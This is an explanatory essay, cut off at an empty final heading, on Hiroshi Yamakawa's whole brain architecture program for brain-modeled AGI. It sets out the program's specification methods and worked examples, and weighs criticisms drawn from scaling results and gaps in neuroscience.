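# Criticisms of Hiroshi Yamakawa's whole brain architecture program, and the replies

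## How the whole brain architecture program is meant to work

The whole brain architecture (WBA) approach is a Japanese research program that aims at artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle the wide range of problems people can, including ones its designers did not foresee. It takes the brain's overall wiring plan as a blueprint and fills in the parts with machine learning, software that learns its skills from data or experience. The organization behind it is the non-profit Whole Brain Architecture Initiative (WBAI), whose chairperson, the AI researcher Hiroshi Yamakawa, is the program's main advocate.

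Yamakawa studied physics and then engineering at the University of Tokyo, and joined Fujitsu Laboratories in 1992. In 2014 he founded the Dwango AI Laboratory, which he directed until March 2019. He is a principal researcher at the University of Tokyo and a director of the AI Alignment Network (alignment means making an AI system's goals and conduct fit what people want).

The program grew out of a seminar. In a Future of Life Institute interview, *Full Transcript* (2017), Yamakawa says that he and two colleagues, Yutaka Matsuo and Yuuji Ichisugi, held the first open meeting on whole brain architecture in December 2013. The chairman of Dwango, an internet company best known for a video-sharing site, attended a meeting in 2014, and an offer to set up the laboratory followed. WBAI dates from August 2015. *The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative*, by Arakawa and Yamakawa, describes WBAI's work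 as seminars, hackathons, teaching materials and shared software platforms, so the organization promotes research as much as it conducts it.

WBAI wants AGI to be a public good, and Yamakawa thinks modeling it on the brain helps. Researchers have proposed many architectures for general AI but have found it hard to pool their efforts, because each group starts from its own design. Nobody owns the brain's design, and anyone can consult it. Yamakawa told the Future of Life Institute that if hundreds of people contribute modules to one brain-shaped platform, it will be difficult for the result to become "someone's" thing. This argument is stronger for the building stage than for what comes after, since a company that wants a private AGI can also use an open blueprint. Yamakawa saw this danger and gave it as a reason for WBAI to attract as many outside developers as possible. WBAI's official target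 at the time was AGI by around 2030.

### The central hypothesis and the search problem

The program's central hypothesis, as Yamakawa states it in *The whole brain architecture approach* (2021), is that the brain's functions come from a combination of parts with well-defined jobs, and that machine learning can imitate each part. If these imitations are connected the way the parts are connected in the brain, the resulting system should have abilities similar to or greater than a person's.

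By 2017 Yamakawa thought a fair number of the parts already existed. Convolutional neural networks, which recognize images, had by some accounts surpassed the part of the brain between the visual cortex and the temporal lobe. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from reward, had a counterpart in the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. Researchers were modeling the cerebellum as a perceptron, a simple kind of neural network. Yamakawa told the Future of Life Institute that, for the sake of argument, the work could be called one third finished. These examples are decent evidence that software can do the jobs of some brain regions, but weaker evidence that it does them the way the brain does, because two systems can recognize a cat equally well using very different internal processes.

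Yamakawa argued in 2021 that AGI developers need the brain as a guide because the space of possible designs is too large to search without one. No single theory covers all of intelligence, so developers combine computational mechanisms and tune them on one limited problem after another. He doubted that this would ever produce a system that could handle problems it wasn't tuned for. Even 20 modules allow 380 one-way links between them. Since each link can be present or absent, there are 2^380 possible wiring patterns, or roughly 10^114, before anyone chooses an algorithm for a single module. A computer could in principle search the design space, but Yamakawa judged that the necessary computing power was out of reach for the time being.

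The brain is a design that already works, and considering only designs that resemble it rules out most of the candidates for AGI. Yamakawa argues that this would speed up the development of AGI. He does not say that AGI has to be brain-like, and he grants that machine intelligence need not respect biological limits. He also sees a social benefit, since researchers who agree on little else might accept a brain-like architecture as a milestone.

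WBAI uses the brain as what Yamakawa has called a "coarse reference", whereas brain emulation aims to simulate the brain's physical processes in detail. Yamakawa thinks emulation could well succeed if science ever described those processes fully. But nobody can yet record a whole brain's activity finely enough, and even with such a recording it would be hard to work out from the cells' chemistry what they are computing.

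### From anatomy to a specification

For the first few years, WBAI had the idea but no procedure for carrying it out. Three obstacles emerged in that time, according to *脳を参考としてヒトのような汎用人工知能を開発する方法論を標準化*, a September 2021 University of Tokyo press release on the standard method Yamakawa devised in response. Few people know both neuroscience and software engineering, and training more is hard. The findings relevant to the whole brain are too many for one person to keep in mind while designing. It was also unclear how much anatomical detail the software should copy.

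The response was to have people who know the brain write a specification for software developers to build from. WBAI calls the specification a brain reference architecture (BRA) and the procedure BRA-driven development. A BRA consists of a map of the brain's wiring and a hypothesis about what each part computes.

Yamakawa first had to choose how much of the brain's detail to copy. A diagram with one box for the neocortex and one for the hippocampus is too vague to build from, because nearly any program would fit it. Copying the metabolism inside each neuron makes the design unmanageable and requires more computation, and most of the added detail may have nothing to do with thinking. He chose the level between the two, which neuroscientists call mesoscopic. Its smallest unit is the "uniform circuit", a population of mostly identical neurons in one brain region.

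The program uses the uniform circuit as its unit because a receiving neuron can distinguish chemically which type of neuron is contacting it. Signals from one type can therefore count as one kind of message, much as a variable passed between pieces of software carries one kind of content. A uniform circuit in the brain thus corresponds to a variable in the software, which gives anatomists and programmers a shared unit. In some well-studied regions, the variables in computational models do match uniform circuits. The program assumes that they match elsewhere too, which the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative's (WBAI's) own manual, the *Brain-morphic Software Design Guide* (2023), labels a hypothesis.

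Designers then record the anatomy in a graph called the brain information flow (BIF). Its nodes are circuits, which may overlap and may be as large as the entire visual cortex. Its links are bundles of axons, the fibers that carry signals from one circuit to another. A link can end at any circuit but must start from a uniform one, so that the kind of signal it carries is always clear. Entries can also record neurotransmitters, whether the cells excite or inhibit their targets, and rough counts of cells and axons. The counts are tedious to gather, but the number of axons in a bundle limits how much information it can carry, which helps designers infer what the circuits at either end might be doing. Where human data are missing, designers use data from other mammals.

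The other half of the BRA, the hypothetical component diagram (HCD), describes what each circuit is for, which the BIF does not. Software engineers use component diagrams to show what each part of a program does and what the parts pass to one another. An HCD is a component diagram in which every component must match a circuit in the BIF and every dependency between components must match a connection. To produce one, WBAI breaks the overall task of a brain region into smaller functions that fit the wiring, a procedure it calls Structure-constrained Interface Decomposition (SCID).

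The diagram is called "hypothetical" because it may be wrong. One circuit can have several HCDs, and they may contradict each other. Yamakawa would register rival diagrams as long as each passes review, because neuroscience often has competing hypotheses that nobody can yet rule out, and choosing too early could discard the correct design.

### A worked case: the basal ganglia

The example in the 2021 paper is the basal ganglia, which help an animal choose what to do. A common account in neuroscience is that they carry out a form of reinforcement learning called actor-critic. An "actor" chooses actions, a "critic" estimates how much reward to expect from the present situation, and both learn from the gap between what the critic expected and what happened. In its usual form that gap, the temporal-difference (TD) error, is

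δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward just received, V(s) and V(s′) are the values the critic gives to the old and new situations, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts the future. If the critic values the old situation at 5 and the new one at 6, the reward is 1, and γ is 0.9, then δ = 1 + 0.9 × 6 − 5 = 1.4. A positive δ means things went better than expected, so the action that led there becomes more likely next time, while a negative δ makes it less likely.

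Yamakawa maps the BIF, the anatomical half of the BRA, onto the HCD, the software half. One uniform circuit in the BIF lies in the matrix, a type of tissue in the striatum, which is the main entry point of the basal ganglia. In the HCD, this circuit becomes the component that calculates the values of actions. Another uniform circuit lies in the substantia nigra pars compacta, a small cluster of cells that releases dopamine, and it becomes the component that calculates the TD error. The links between circuits are mapped too, so the path labeled "dopamine" in the BIF is labeled "TD error" in the HCD.

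A programmer can use this diagram to write a component that computes δ and sends it where the arrow points, without knowing what dopamine is.

This example is an easy one, though. Yamakawa calls it well known, and he adapted the diagram from earlier publications, including a 2008 paper by Takahashi, Schoenbaum and Niv. So it shows that the format can hold an answer neuroscientists already had. For most of the brain they have no such answer, and someone still has to come up with the right-hand side of the diagram.

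### Building, merging and checking

Systems made of several learning components are hard to control, because each component may drift from what its designer intended and the others then learn from its mistakes. WBAI's remedy is to first build the whole system from simple stand-ins that follow fixed rules. Once that version runs, developers replace the stand-ins with learning components a few at a time, steering the system toward the behavior in the HCD.

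Each HCD assumes a particular task, so software that follows it will do that task and probably little else. The generality is supposed to come from merging these programs. For example, one team might write a program that finds its way through a maze, and another might write one that tracks where an object was last seen, with both including a component for the same circuit in the hippocampus. Developers would otherwise have little reason to think the two pieces of code belong together, but the BIF gives them a shared map that shows the match. They can then keep whichever component is more faithful to the brain, or write a new one that combines the strengths of both. The hope is that repeating this across many tasks and regions will make knowledge gained on one task available for others.

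This step is important because it is supposed to turn a collection of narrow programs into a general one. In 2021, Yamakawa said WBAI planned to do it.

Software also tends to wander from its blueprint as programmers make it work, and a program that has wandered far enough is back in the enormous design space the brain was supposed to shrink. Hence two checks. Reviewers compare the BRA with the neuroscience literature, since most of the programmers who use it could not spot a mistake in it. Then developers compare the software with the BRA, and WBAI calls the degree of match fidelity. Yamakawa lists four ways to estimate it:

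- whether the program's structure matches the BIF
- whether each component behaves as the HCD specifies
- whether its activity reproduces features of real neural activity, such as timing
- how well the system as a whole performs

He also suggests deliberately damaging part of the software to see whether it fails the way a person with a brain injury does. High fidelity means little if the BRA is wrong, so the software check depends on the quality of the earlier review.

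The roadmap to AGI has four milestones: a BIF for almost the whole brain, HCDs to cover it, integrated software on the same scale, and then a long search for a working AGI within the reduced space, with the constraints changing as neuroscience advances. Yamakawa accepted that something might still be missing once all the known mechanisms were running together, but he expected the gap to be easier to see at that point. The anatomical work has progressed faster than the software. The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative has compiled BIF data for the entire brain and runs a website where researchers submit BRA data for review. On the software, Yamakawa, Tawatsuji and colleagues (2025), in *A Study on the Brain-Morphic Software Implementation and Testing System (BITS)*, write that the approach "struggles with building large-scale brain-inspired systems", and they propose a new framework to take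 developers from design to testing.

### Three claims, and where the objections come from

The program rests on three claims, and each has drawn an objection.

1. The brain is a useful guide to AGI, because it narrows the search for a design. The objection is that developers have gone a very long way by scaling, which means training general-purpose networks with more computation and data, and they did it without copying anatomy.
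2. Enough is known about the brain for it to serve as a guide. Against this, neuroscientists can say what the circuits compute in only a few regions.
3. A brain-like AGI will be safer to live with. Yamakawa (2024), in *[Call for Participants] 1st International Whole Brain Architecture Workshop*, says that such systems are inherently easier to interpret and more compatible with people. The reply is that people are not reliably safe either.

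Hardly any of this criticism names Yamakawa, and few published critiques address WBAI in particular. The clearest example is a passing remark in *Substrate-Agnostic Cognitive Architecture*, where the pseudonymous blogger innomen calls WBAI the closest existing effort to his or her own proposal, but adds that it is underfunded and has not produced a working integrated system. The post gives no evidence and would carry little weight by itself, but the point about integration is consistent with what Yamakawa and his colleagues admitted in 2025.

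The objections come from the wider debate about brain-inspired AI and from WBAI's own papers, in which it is fairly frank about what is missing. An argument from the wider debate may have been aimed at a different approach, such as simulating every neuron, and can be weaker against a program that borrows only the brain's wiring plan.

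## Did scaling make the brain unnecessary as a guide?

When Yamakawa argued in 2021 for using the brain as a guide, no AI system could handle a wide range of unfamiliar problems. Developers have since built systems with very broad abilities by scaling, taking almost nothing from brain anatomy. This is an objection to brain-inspired AI in general, but it applies especially to WBAI, because the program's main argument for using the brain was that it would save developers from an impossible search.

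### The bitter lesson

The argument usually goes back to "The Bitter Lesson", a short 2019 essay by the reinforcement learning researcher Rich Sutton. According to an essay in the magazine Asterisk, the lesson is that simple general-purpose methods with massive computing power and data did better than hand-crafted details, whether from the brain or elsewhere. Sutton's examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each field, building in researchers' knowledge of the problem helped at first, but programs that relied on more search or learning later did better.

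Brain-inspired AI had been popular before then. In 2013 the AI company DeepMind built a system that learned to play Atari video games, partly by replaying its past experience, as the hippocampus seems to do. By around 2020, according to Asterisk, many AI researchers had come to agree with Sutton. The brain had little influence on the design of the transformer, the type of network behind modern language models.

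Yamakawa knew about the turn to scaling when he wrote his 2021 paper. He cited a count of at least 72 AGI projects at the end of 2020, and grouped WBA with OpenAI because both started around 2015, as deep learning was taking off. He called OpenAI's language-model results remarkable, but they did not change his view that the brain was needed as a guide.

His design-space argument shows that trying wirings one by one is hopeless, but there are other ways to search. The developers of a large language model choose very little of its wiring. They stack many near-identical layers, and training then adjusts billions of connection strengths in small steps, moving each in the direction that reduces the model's prediction errors. This process produces any division of labor within the network, so the designers don't need to know in advance which parts the finished system will contain.

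Progress also became fairly predictable. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that a model's error falls as a power of its size:

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

Here L is the error in predicting new text, N is roughly the number of adjustable connection strengths, and N_c is a constant. Making the model ten times larger multiplies the error by 10^−0.076, or about 0.84, as long as data and training increase enough to match. So a developer with enough money could reduce the error by about 16% without a theory of intelligence or a map of the brain.

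Part of Sutton's argument doesn't apply to WBA, because its modules learn from data. But WBAI specifies by hand which modules exist, what each one does, and what they send to one another. A large network learns this sort of structure in training. If WBAI gets a module's job wrong, more data won't necessarily fix it.

Even WBAI's best example supports its case less than it seems to, because here neuroscientists took the useful idea from AI. Sutton helped develop temporal-difference learning, the method in the basal ganglia diagram. Computer scientists had this method, which grew partly out of the psychology of animal learning, before neuroscientists matched its error signal to dopamine.

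Some of Yamakawa's allies doubted more openly than he did that scaling would be enough. Yuuji Ichisugi, who helped him start the WBA seminars, assumed that an AGI could not acquire its knowledge through computing power alone. Ichisugi (2021) wrote in *報酬最大化原理にもとづく脳型AGIアーキテクチャの構想*, a set of slides on a brain-like AGI design, that it would need built-in prior knowledge and knowledge passed on by others. Only the need for knowledge from others has held up, since language models get most of their knowledge from text that people wrote.

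Doubts about scaling were still common in 2025. That May, *強化学習で行動・推論・対話の制御プログラムを獲得する脳型AGIアーキテクチャの設計* (Ichisugi, Takahashi and colleagues, 2025) cited a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% of respondents doubted that scaling would reach AGI. Citing this was reasonable at the time, but the figure reflects researchers' expectations, which can now be compared with results.

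### A test on unfamiliar problems

The broad knowledge of language models doesn't by itself refute the 2021 premise. A system trained on much of the internet might answer thousands of kinds of questions because its training data included similar ones. Yamakawa's doubt was about problems nobody had tuned the system for.

ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, addresses that doubt more directly. It puts the player into small game-like environments without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by experiment. When the foundation launched the test in March 2026, it reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that people could solve all the environments and that the leading models scored under 1%, so the 2021 premise still looked sound at that point.

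By November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79% on the standard setup, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the same setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

The standard scores matter more here, because an adapted setup may include some help from its human designers. Developers also had eight months to learn what kind of game to expect, which makes the November scores a somewhat weaker test of novelty than the March ones. Still, scores rose from under 1% to over 70% in those months, and neither company describes its models as copies of the brain's wiring. This makes it very hard to maintain that developers need the brain as a guide to build a system that can deal with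 unfamiliar problems.

It is unclear whether the brain would have helped, because the two approaches have not been compared fairly. WBAI is a small non-profit, and nobody has given a design like WBAI's anything close to the computing power behind Claude or GPT. A follower of Sutton would answer that general methods attract computing power because they use it so well. That is a decent answer, but brain-like wiring might still get more out of the same hardware.

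### What the brain may still have to offer

Sakana AI, a Japanese company whose chief technology officer, Llion Jones, co-invented the transformer, has made the best recent case for looking beyond scaling. Announcing a research group to look for alternatives, Sakana AI (2026) pointed out that biological intelligence learns continuously and needs far less data to generalize well. A person who learns a colleague's name today usually knows it tomorrow, but a language model's connection strengths normally stay fixed after training, so it can use a new fact later only if it is given the fact again, looks it up, or is trained further.

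Sakana AI also wrote in September that current systems "falter badly in the face of genuinely novel situations". The ARC-AGI-3 scores from two months later weaken that point but don't affect the points about data and continuous learning. The company doesn't expect to need a replica of the brain, and it says brain-like efficiency would be worth having even if scaling leads to AGI.

But Sakana AI mostly borrows different things from the brain than WBAI does. One of its designs, the Continuous Thought Machine, gives artificial neurons more of the internal structure of real ones and represents information through the timing of groups of neurons. In another project, the company is seeking to replace backpropagation, the standard training method, which passes error signals back through the whole network in a way Sakana calls biologically impossible. Its alternative uses local updates and can train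 networks of up to 1,000 layers.

WBAI, by contrast, leaves the learning inside each circuit to ordinary methods. If a module learns the way today's networks do, it will probably need as much data, however brain-like the connections around it are. The framework that Yamakawa and colleagues proposed in 2025 leaves some room to fix this, because developers can build each circuit from either a model that fires in spikes, as real neurons do, or a more abstract network that needs less computation. But the spiking option is meant for biological accuracy, and spikes alone wouldn't make a system learn from fewer examples.

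The Asterisk essay places the gap in training signals, meaning what a system gets rewarded or corrected for. It argues that AI researchers have largely mastered architectures and learning rules but have done much less with these signals. The essay builds on the work of Steve Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, who divides the brain into two parts. A learning part, which includes the neocortex, starts out nearly blank. A mostly hardwired steering part, in the hypothalamus and brainstem, supplies the signals that determine what the first part learns.

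A 2023 paper that the essay cites provides some evidence for this picture. Fei Chen and colleagues found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if evolution shaped those regions in the most detail. The theory's details are still far from confirmed.

If Byrnes is right, AI developers can learn something from the brain, but it may not be what WBAI has worked on most. An AI system would learn much of the neocortex's organization for itself, while developers would copy the older structures underneath. In 2021 Yamakawa was not very worried about the lack of a brain-wide map of neurotransmitters for mammals, since researchers had studied the regions involved in higher intelligence in detail, but he added that WBAI might need such data for regions below the cortex.

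Researchers also disagree about how closely to follow the brain. *Bridging Brains and Machines* (2025), a survey of the field, reports an argument that the brain is needlessly complex, so AGI developers should take inspiration only from high-level functions such as reasoning. The counterargument is that observing and implementing those functions directly is unrealistic. WBAI works at a middle level of detail to try to avoid both problems. The survey also notes that reasoning improves with scale in language models, much as it did in the evolution of the brain. On that reading, scaling is a lesson from the brain that developers can apply without a map of its wiring.

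Investors have meanwhile put a lot of money into Thomas Reardon's startup, Flourish, whose methods are closer to WBAI's. Reardon created Internet Explorer and later took a doctorate in neuroscience. Flourish studies maps of the connections between neurons and tries to turn what it finds into new AI designs (The Next Web, *The man who built Internet Explorer wants to teach AI to think*). In the brain, most neurons are not connected to most others, and a neuron fires only when its input passes a threshold. A conventional neural network does far more computation at every step.

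Flourish's main selling point is energy efficiency. SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026) reports the company's claim that a server-grade graphics card uses about 30 times more energy than the brain to process information. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so one card would use about 600, and large models run on many cards. SiliconANGLE, citing Wired, put the funding round at $500 million and the company's value at $2.5 billion, with about a fifth of the money coming from Amazon founder Jeff Bezos.

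The size of the round is weak evidence that the idea works. When Reardon was raising the money, Flourish had no product and had shown no working model or benchmark result, as The Next Web noted. One of the main investors was Lux Capital, where Reardon is a venture partner, according to Bloomberg's *Startup Bringing Brains to AI Aims for $2.5 Billion Valuation* (2026). The investors are betting that brain wiring can make AI cheaper to run, which could be true even though developers don't need it to make AI general.

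### From reaching AGI to converting it

Yamakawa had already accepted in 2021 that AGI need not be brain-like. The success of scaling has removed most of the reason to think that connecting modules like the parts of the brain is the quickest way to AGI. It does not refute the program's central hypothesis, because such modules might still add up to a human-like intelligence.

By 2024, Yamakawa was planning for the possibility that another project would build AGI first. In *超知能と人類の架け橋としてのヒト脳型AI*, a one-page article on human brain-like AI as a bridge between people and superintelligence, Yamakawa (2024) says it is important to be ready to convert the earliest AGIs into a human brain-like form, whichever project builds the first one. WBAI therefore plans to produce the design information and publish it as soon as possible. Yamakawa favors this form because people could interpret such a system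 by comparing its computations with brain activity, so it could help them and a superintelligence understand each other.

The plan is part of a broader change in his work. The same year, Yamakawa, Hayashi and Okamoto (2024), in *Toward the Post-Singularity Symbiosis Research*, proposed a field of research on how people could survive and live well alongside superintelligence even if they cannot control it. Someone with that worry would care less about who builds the first AGI than about what kinds of AGI exist soon afterwards.

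WBAI's technical work also starts from a different problem now. In 2021 the problem was that nobody knew how to build AGI. In a 2025 abstract, Yamakawa and colleagues begin by granting that recent AI performs remarkably well, but say that modeling the human brain is still a crucial challenge. The program for that talk lists "Human Brain-morphic AGI" as a keyword, a term for one kind of AGI among others.

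Yamakawa and Yoshimasa Tawatsuji later published "The Enduring Value of Human Brain-morphic AGI in the Era of Universal Intelligence ...", which is listed in the contents of the March 2026 issue of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence's journal, *Artificial Intelligence* (Vol. 41, No. 2). The title is thin evidence of the article's argument, but "enduring value" fits a case for keeping a human-like AGI around when other powerful systems already exist better than it fits a claim that developers cannot do without one.

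Yamakawa gave this reason for the program before scaling had succeeded. In the Future of Life Institute's *Understanding Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), he said that WBA would make it easier to create an AI with the same behavior and sense of values as people. He added that it would be comparatively easy to communicate with an AI designed to think like a human, even if superintelligence overtook human intelligence. But in 2017 this reason accompanied a roadmap to AGI, and now it has to justify most of the program without support from that roadmap.

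Yamakawa has in effect conceded that AGI can be built without following the brain, because preparing to convert other people's AGIs only makes sense if they can build them that way. He has changed the goal from reaching AGI to adding a human-like kind of AGI. Sutton's bitter lesson is about what makes systems capable, so it doesn't refute a goal that concerns which systems people can live with.

The lesson does make the new goal harder to reach. A company that already owns a working AGI would need a reason to pay for a second version modeled on the brain, which will probably do less with the same computing power if Sutton is right. Someone would have to persuade the company, or a government that regulates it, that the brain-like version is safer by enough to justify building it.

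The 2024 article states the aim of conversion but doesn't describe a procedure, so it is also unclear what conversion would involve. A trained transformer has no part that corresponds to the striatum or the hippocampus, so engineers could not simply rearrange it into a brain. They would more likely have to build a new system from WBAI's specification, perhaps with the existing AGI doing much of the work.

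Scaling could help with the last step of Yamakawa's roadmap, the long search among brain-like candidates, because an AGI built by someone else might be able to carry it out. That AGI would still need a specification for judging which candidates are brain-like. WBAI has been trying to collect one, and it set up a meeting, WBAI's *[Call for Participation] The 2nd International Whole Brain Architecture Workshop*, for researchers to share reference data for it. WBAI will have less time to finish the specification if other developers move faster.

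## Is enough known about the brain to copy its design?

WBAI can build a human-like AGI, or make an existing AGI human-like, only if its description of the human brain is roughly right. This accuracy matters more under the new goal than under the old one. When the goal was simply AGI, a working system that turned out to differ from the brain would still have been a great success. It would be much less useful now that the goal is a human-like AGI.

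Yamakawa himself listed most of the gaps in neuroscience, and his list is the best evidence that too little is known to copy the brain's design. In 2021 he wrote that neuroscientists had described the operating principles of only a few brain regions. Much of the anatomy was also unknown.

### The missing data

Ideally, a BIF would describe every uniform circuit in the brain, but Yamakawa judged that neuroscience was still far from having the data to do this. Where anatomists can't yet tell small circuits apart, designers have to treat them as one larger circuit.

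The data are better for mice than for people. One atlas gives the number of neurons in each region of the mouse brain, and another lets researchers estimate what share of a region's output goes to each target. Multiplying the neuron count by that share gives a rough number of axons, so designers would record about 20,000 axons for a region that had 100,000 neurons and sent 20% of its output to a target. They couldn't do this for people, because nobody had comprehensive neuron counts for the human brain. Yamakawa also found no whole-brain map of neurotransmitters for any mammal, although one existed for fruit flies.

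The BIF therefore combines data from several species, and Yamakawa calls the result "chimeric". It mainly uses human data for the neocortex and often relies on monkey and rodent data elsewhere. This is a reasonable risk for evolutionarily old structures such as the basal ganglia, which are similar across mammals. The risk is greater where those structures connect to the neocortex, because no animal has ever had a human neocortex connected to a rat hippocampus.

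Some of the gaps have narrowed. Carboncopies, a non-profit that promotes brain emulation, reports complete wiring maps for the fruit fly and the zebrafish, and substantial synapse-level datasets for mice and people. In 2023, Zizhen Yao and colleagues at the Allen Institute published an atlas of cell types across the whole mouse brain, including the neurotransmitters the cells use, so that gap has mostly closed for mice. But the detailed human maps cover only small pieces of tissue, and neither the wiring data nor the atlas provides neuron counts for every region of the human brain.

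More anatomical data also wouldn't settle what the circuits compute. Carboncopies thinks the main difficulty has moved from collecting data to building and validating working models. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, an essay on what it would take to emulate a human brain, treats recording the brain's activity as a separate requirement from mapping its wiring. WBAI needs far less detail than an emulation would, but recordings are one of the few ways its designers could find out which guess about a circuit is right.

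### Guessing function from wiring

Neuroscientists usually find out what a circuit does by looking for activity that tracks something recognizable. Place cells in the hippocampus, for example, fire when a rat is in a particular spot. Yamakawa points out that this works best in areas close to the senses and muscles, or for clear signals such as reward. Elsewhere, the activity mixes information from many sources and times, so it is hard to say what it represents.

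The SCID method starts from the wiring and the region's overall task instead. Anatomists have mapped the wiring of almost the whole brain at the level WBAI uses, at least in rodents, so designers can try SCID on regions where the usual method has little to offer. It has three steps:

1. Designers gather the anatomy of a region, settle on its overall task, and check that some set of components could perform that task. They do these things in parallel, because a different task may call for a different boundary around the region.
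2. They break the task into smaller functions and list as many ways as they can of assigning those functions to the region's circuits and connections. Each way is a candidate HCD.
3. They reject candidates that conflict with findings from neuroscience, psychology, evolution or development.

Suppose, in an invented example, that a task splits into four functions and designers must assign one to each of four circuits. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to do it. If only circuit A receives signals from the senses, the function that handles sensory input has to go there, which leaves 6. If only circuit D sends signals out of the region, the output function has to go there, which leaves 2. If circuits B and C have the same connections, designers can't use the wiring to choose between the last two candidates. They would need another kind of finding, such as a recording from B.

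Real cases are harder because the designers don't start with the list of four functions. If they break the task down incorrectly at the second step, a wrong candidate may survive the third step because the right one was never on the list.

### The hippocampus as a test case

Ayako Fukawa and colleagues made the first HCD with SCID in 2020. They looked for the circuit that performs path integration (tracking your position by adding up your own movements) and placed it in the medial entorhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus. *Hippocampal formation-inspired probabilistic generative model* (Taniguchi, Fukawa and Yamakawa, 2021) extended the work to the hippocampus and the regions around it.

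Robotics engineers had already worked on a similar problem, called simultaneous localization and mapping (SLAM), in which a robot in an unfamiliar building has to draw a map while working out where it is on that map. Taniguchi and colleagues surveyed the anatomy, took existing SLAM programs as their provisional diagram, and tried to match the parts of SLAM to the brain's circuits.

Taniguchi and colleagues wanted a probabilistic generative model, which describes how a hidden state, such as the robot's location, produces what the robot senses. The robot then reasons backward from its senses to its location. One difficulty was that this kind of model can't contain the loops found in brain circuits. They got around this by assigning every connection either to the forward process or to the backward reasoning, and by treating a signal that returns to its starting point as belonging to the next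 moment in time.

The result was one plausible HCD. They only partly carried out the third step, which is meant to reject wrong hypotheses. Most of their findings came from rodents, and where the neuroscience was uncertain they chose an engineering model that was reasonable and feasible. The anatomy shaped the design, but much of the reason to think it would work came from engineering, because they relied on the success of existing SLAM programs instead of running a new simulation.

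The work did lead to useful software. Taniguchi (2025), in *From Whole-Brain Architecture to General-Purpose Intelligent Robots*, reports that a model inspired by the hippocampus helped a robot locate itself better than conventional models did. It also handled the "kidnapped robot" problem, in which the robot must work out where it is after someone moves it without warning. This is good evidence that the brain can suggest ideas to engineers, but much weaker evidence that the HCD describes a real hippocampus, because a robot can navigate by methods that rats don't use.

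### Does the wiring settle the function?

The neocortex has much the same six-layer structure in every area, so a correct account of that structure would cover a lot of the brain at once. Yamauchi, Tawatsuji and colleagues, in *Data for Brain Reference Architecture of NY24CanonicalCorticalMicrocircuitsInference*, proposed one in January 2025. They gathered the anatomy from seven publications and assumed that the circuit performs Bayesian inference, which combines what an animal expects with what it senses:

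P(state | evidence) ∝ P(evidence | state) × P(state)

Suppose an animal expects a cat with probability 0.6 and a fox with probability 0.4, and then sees a shape that a cat would produce 20% of the time and a fox 60% of the time. Multiplying each expectation by the matching likelihood gives 0.12 for a cat and 0.24 for a fox. Scaling these to sum to 1 gives a one-third chance of a cat and a two-thirds chance of a fox. In the HCD, layer 4 supplies the sensory evidence and one type of layer 5 cell supplies the expectation. Inhibitory neurons do the scaling, and another type of layer 5 cell outputs the result.

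This is a precise hypothesis, and experimenters could test it by recording from the layers. But other researchers have proposed different computations for the same layers, including several versions of predictive coding, in which the cortex mainly passes on the errors in its own predictions. Yamauchi and colleagues acknowledge that the anatomical data are incomplete, because current techniques miss many connections to inhibitory neurons. They used only verified connections, but selected a subset that met the needs of the computation. If designers can choose which connections count, a match between the wiring and the theory is weaker evidence for the theory.

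Designers sometimes have to infer the wiring as well. Anatomists may know that one region projects to another without knowing which cells are involved. *BRA Data Preparation Manual* (Yamakawa, 2022) lets contributors enter a connection between two small circuits based on a known connection between the larger circuits that contain them. Contributors have to record the coarser evidence so others can see how they inferred the connection, but the anatomy rules out fewer designs when connections are inferred this way.

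A well-known experiment on a computer chip suggests that even perfect wiring data can reveal little. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording simulated the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor with 3,510 transistors, while it ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They had the chip's complete wiring and could record from every transistor, which nobody can do with the neurons in a human brain. They then analyzed the chip with standard neuroscience methods, grouping transistors by their connections, comparing their activity with the brightness of the screen, and disabling them one at a time.

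Disabling certain transistors stopped one game and left the others running. A transistor that stopped only Donkey Kong performs some basic operation that the other games happened not to need, but a naive researcher might conclude that it is specific to Donkey Kong. The methods found plenty of structure, but they didn't produce anything like an engineer's explanation of how the chip processes information.

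The experiment is a serious warning for SCID, though it doesn't test the method directly. Jonas and Kording started with data from the chip and tried to infer how it worked, while designers using SCID start with a task and work out how the brain's wiring could perform it. An engineer who suspected that one part of the chip adds numbers would have a decent chance of finding the circuits that carry digits. Designers using SCID have this advantage only when they guess the task correctly. The chip was also an easier case than the brain in one way, because people had built it from parts with separate jobs.

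Yamakawa anticipated the objection that nobody can take a natural brain apart as if an engineer had designed it. He replied that natural selection shaped the brain, so its mechanisms often serve a purpose, and that computational neuroscientists already assume this when they derive an algorithm for some brain function. This is a good answer to the objection that the brain has no purposes to find, but SCID also needs those purposes to correspond to circuits. Evolution can reuse one circuit for several jobs or spread one job over many circuits, and selection will keep either arrangement if the animal does well.

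WBAI's willingness to register contradictory HCDs also creates a problem for developers. If two candidates survived in each of 20 regions, they could be combined into 2^20 whole-brain designs, or about a million. That is far fewer than the 10^114 ways to wire 20 unconstrained modules, so knowledge of the brain would have narrowed the options enormously, but it is still far too many designs to build one by one.

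Comparing neighboring regions could reduce the number further, because one region's output has to make sense as the next region's input. Yamakawa's group seems to have had something like this in mind when it titled a 2022 conference talk "The great crossword". But as in a crossword, a wrong answer entered with confidence can lead to more wrong answers around it.

### Speeding up the reading

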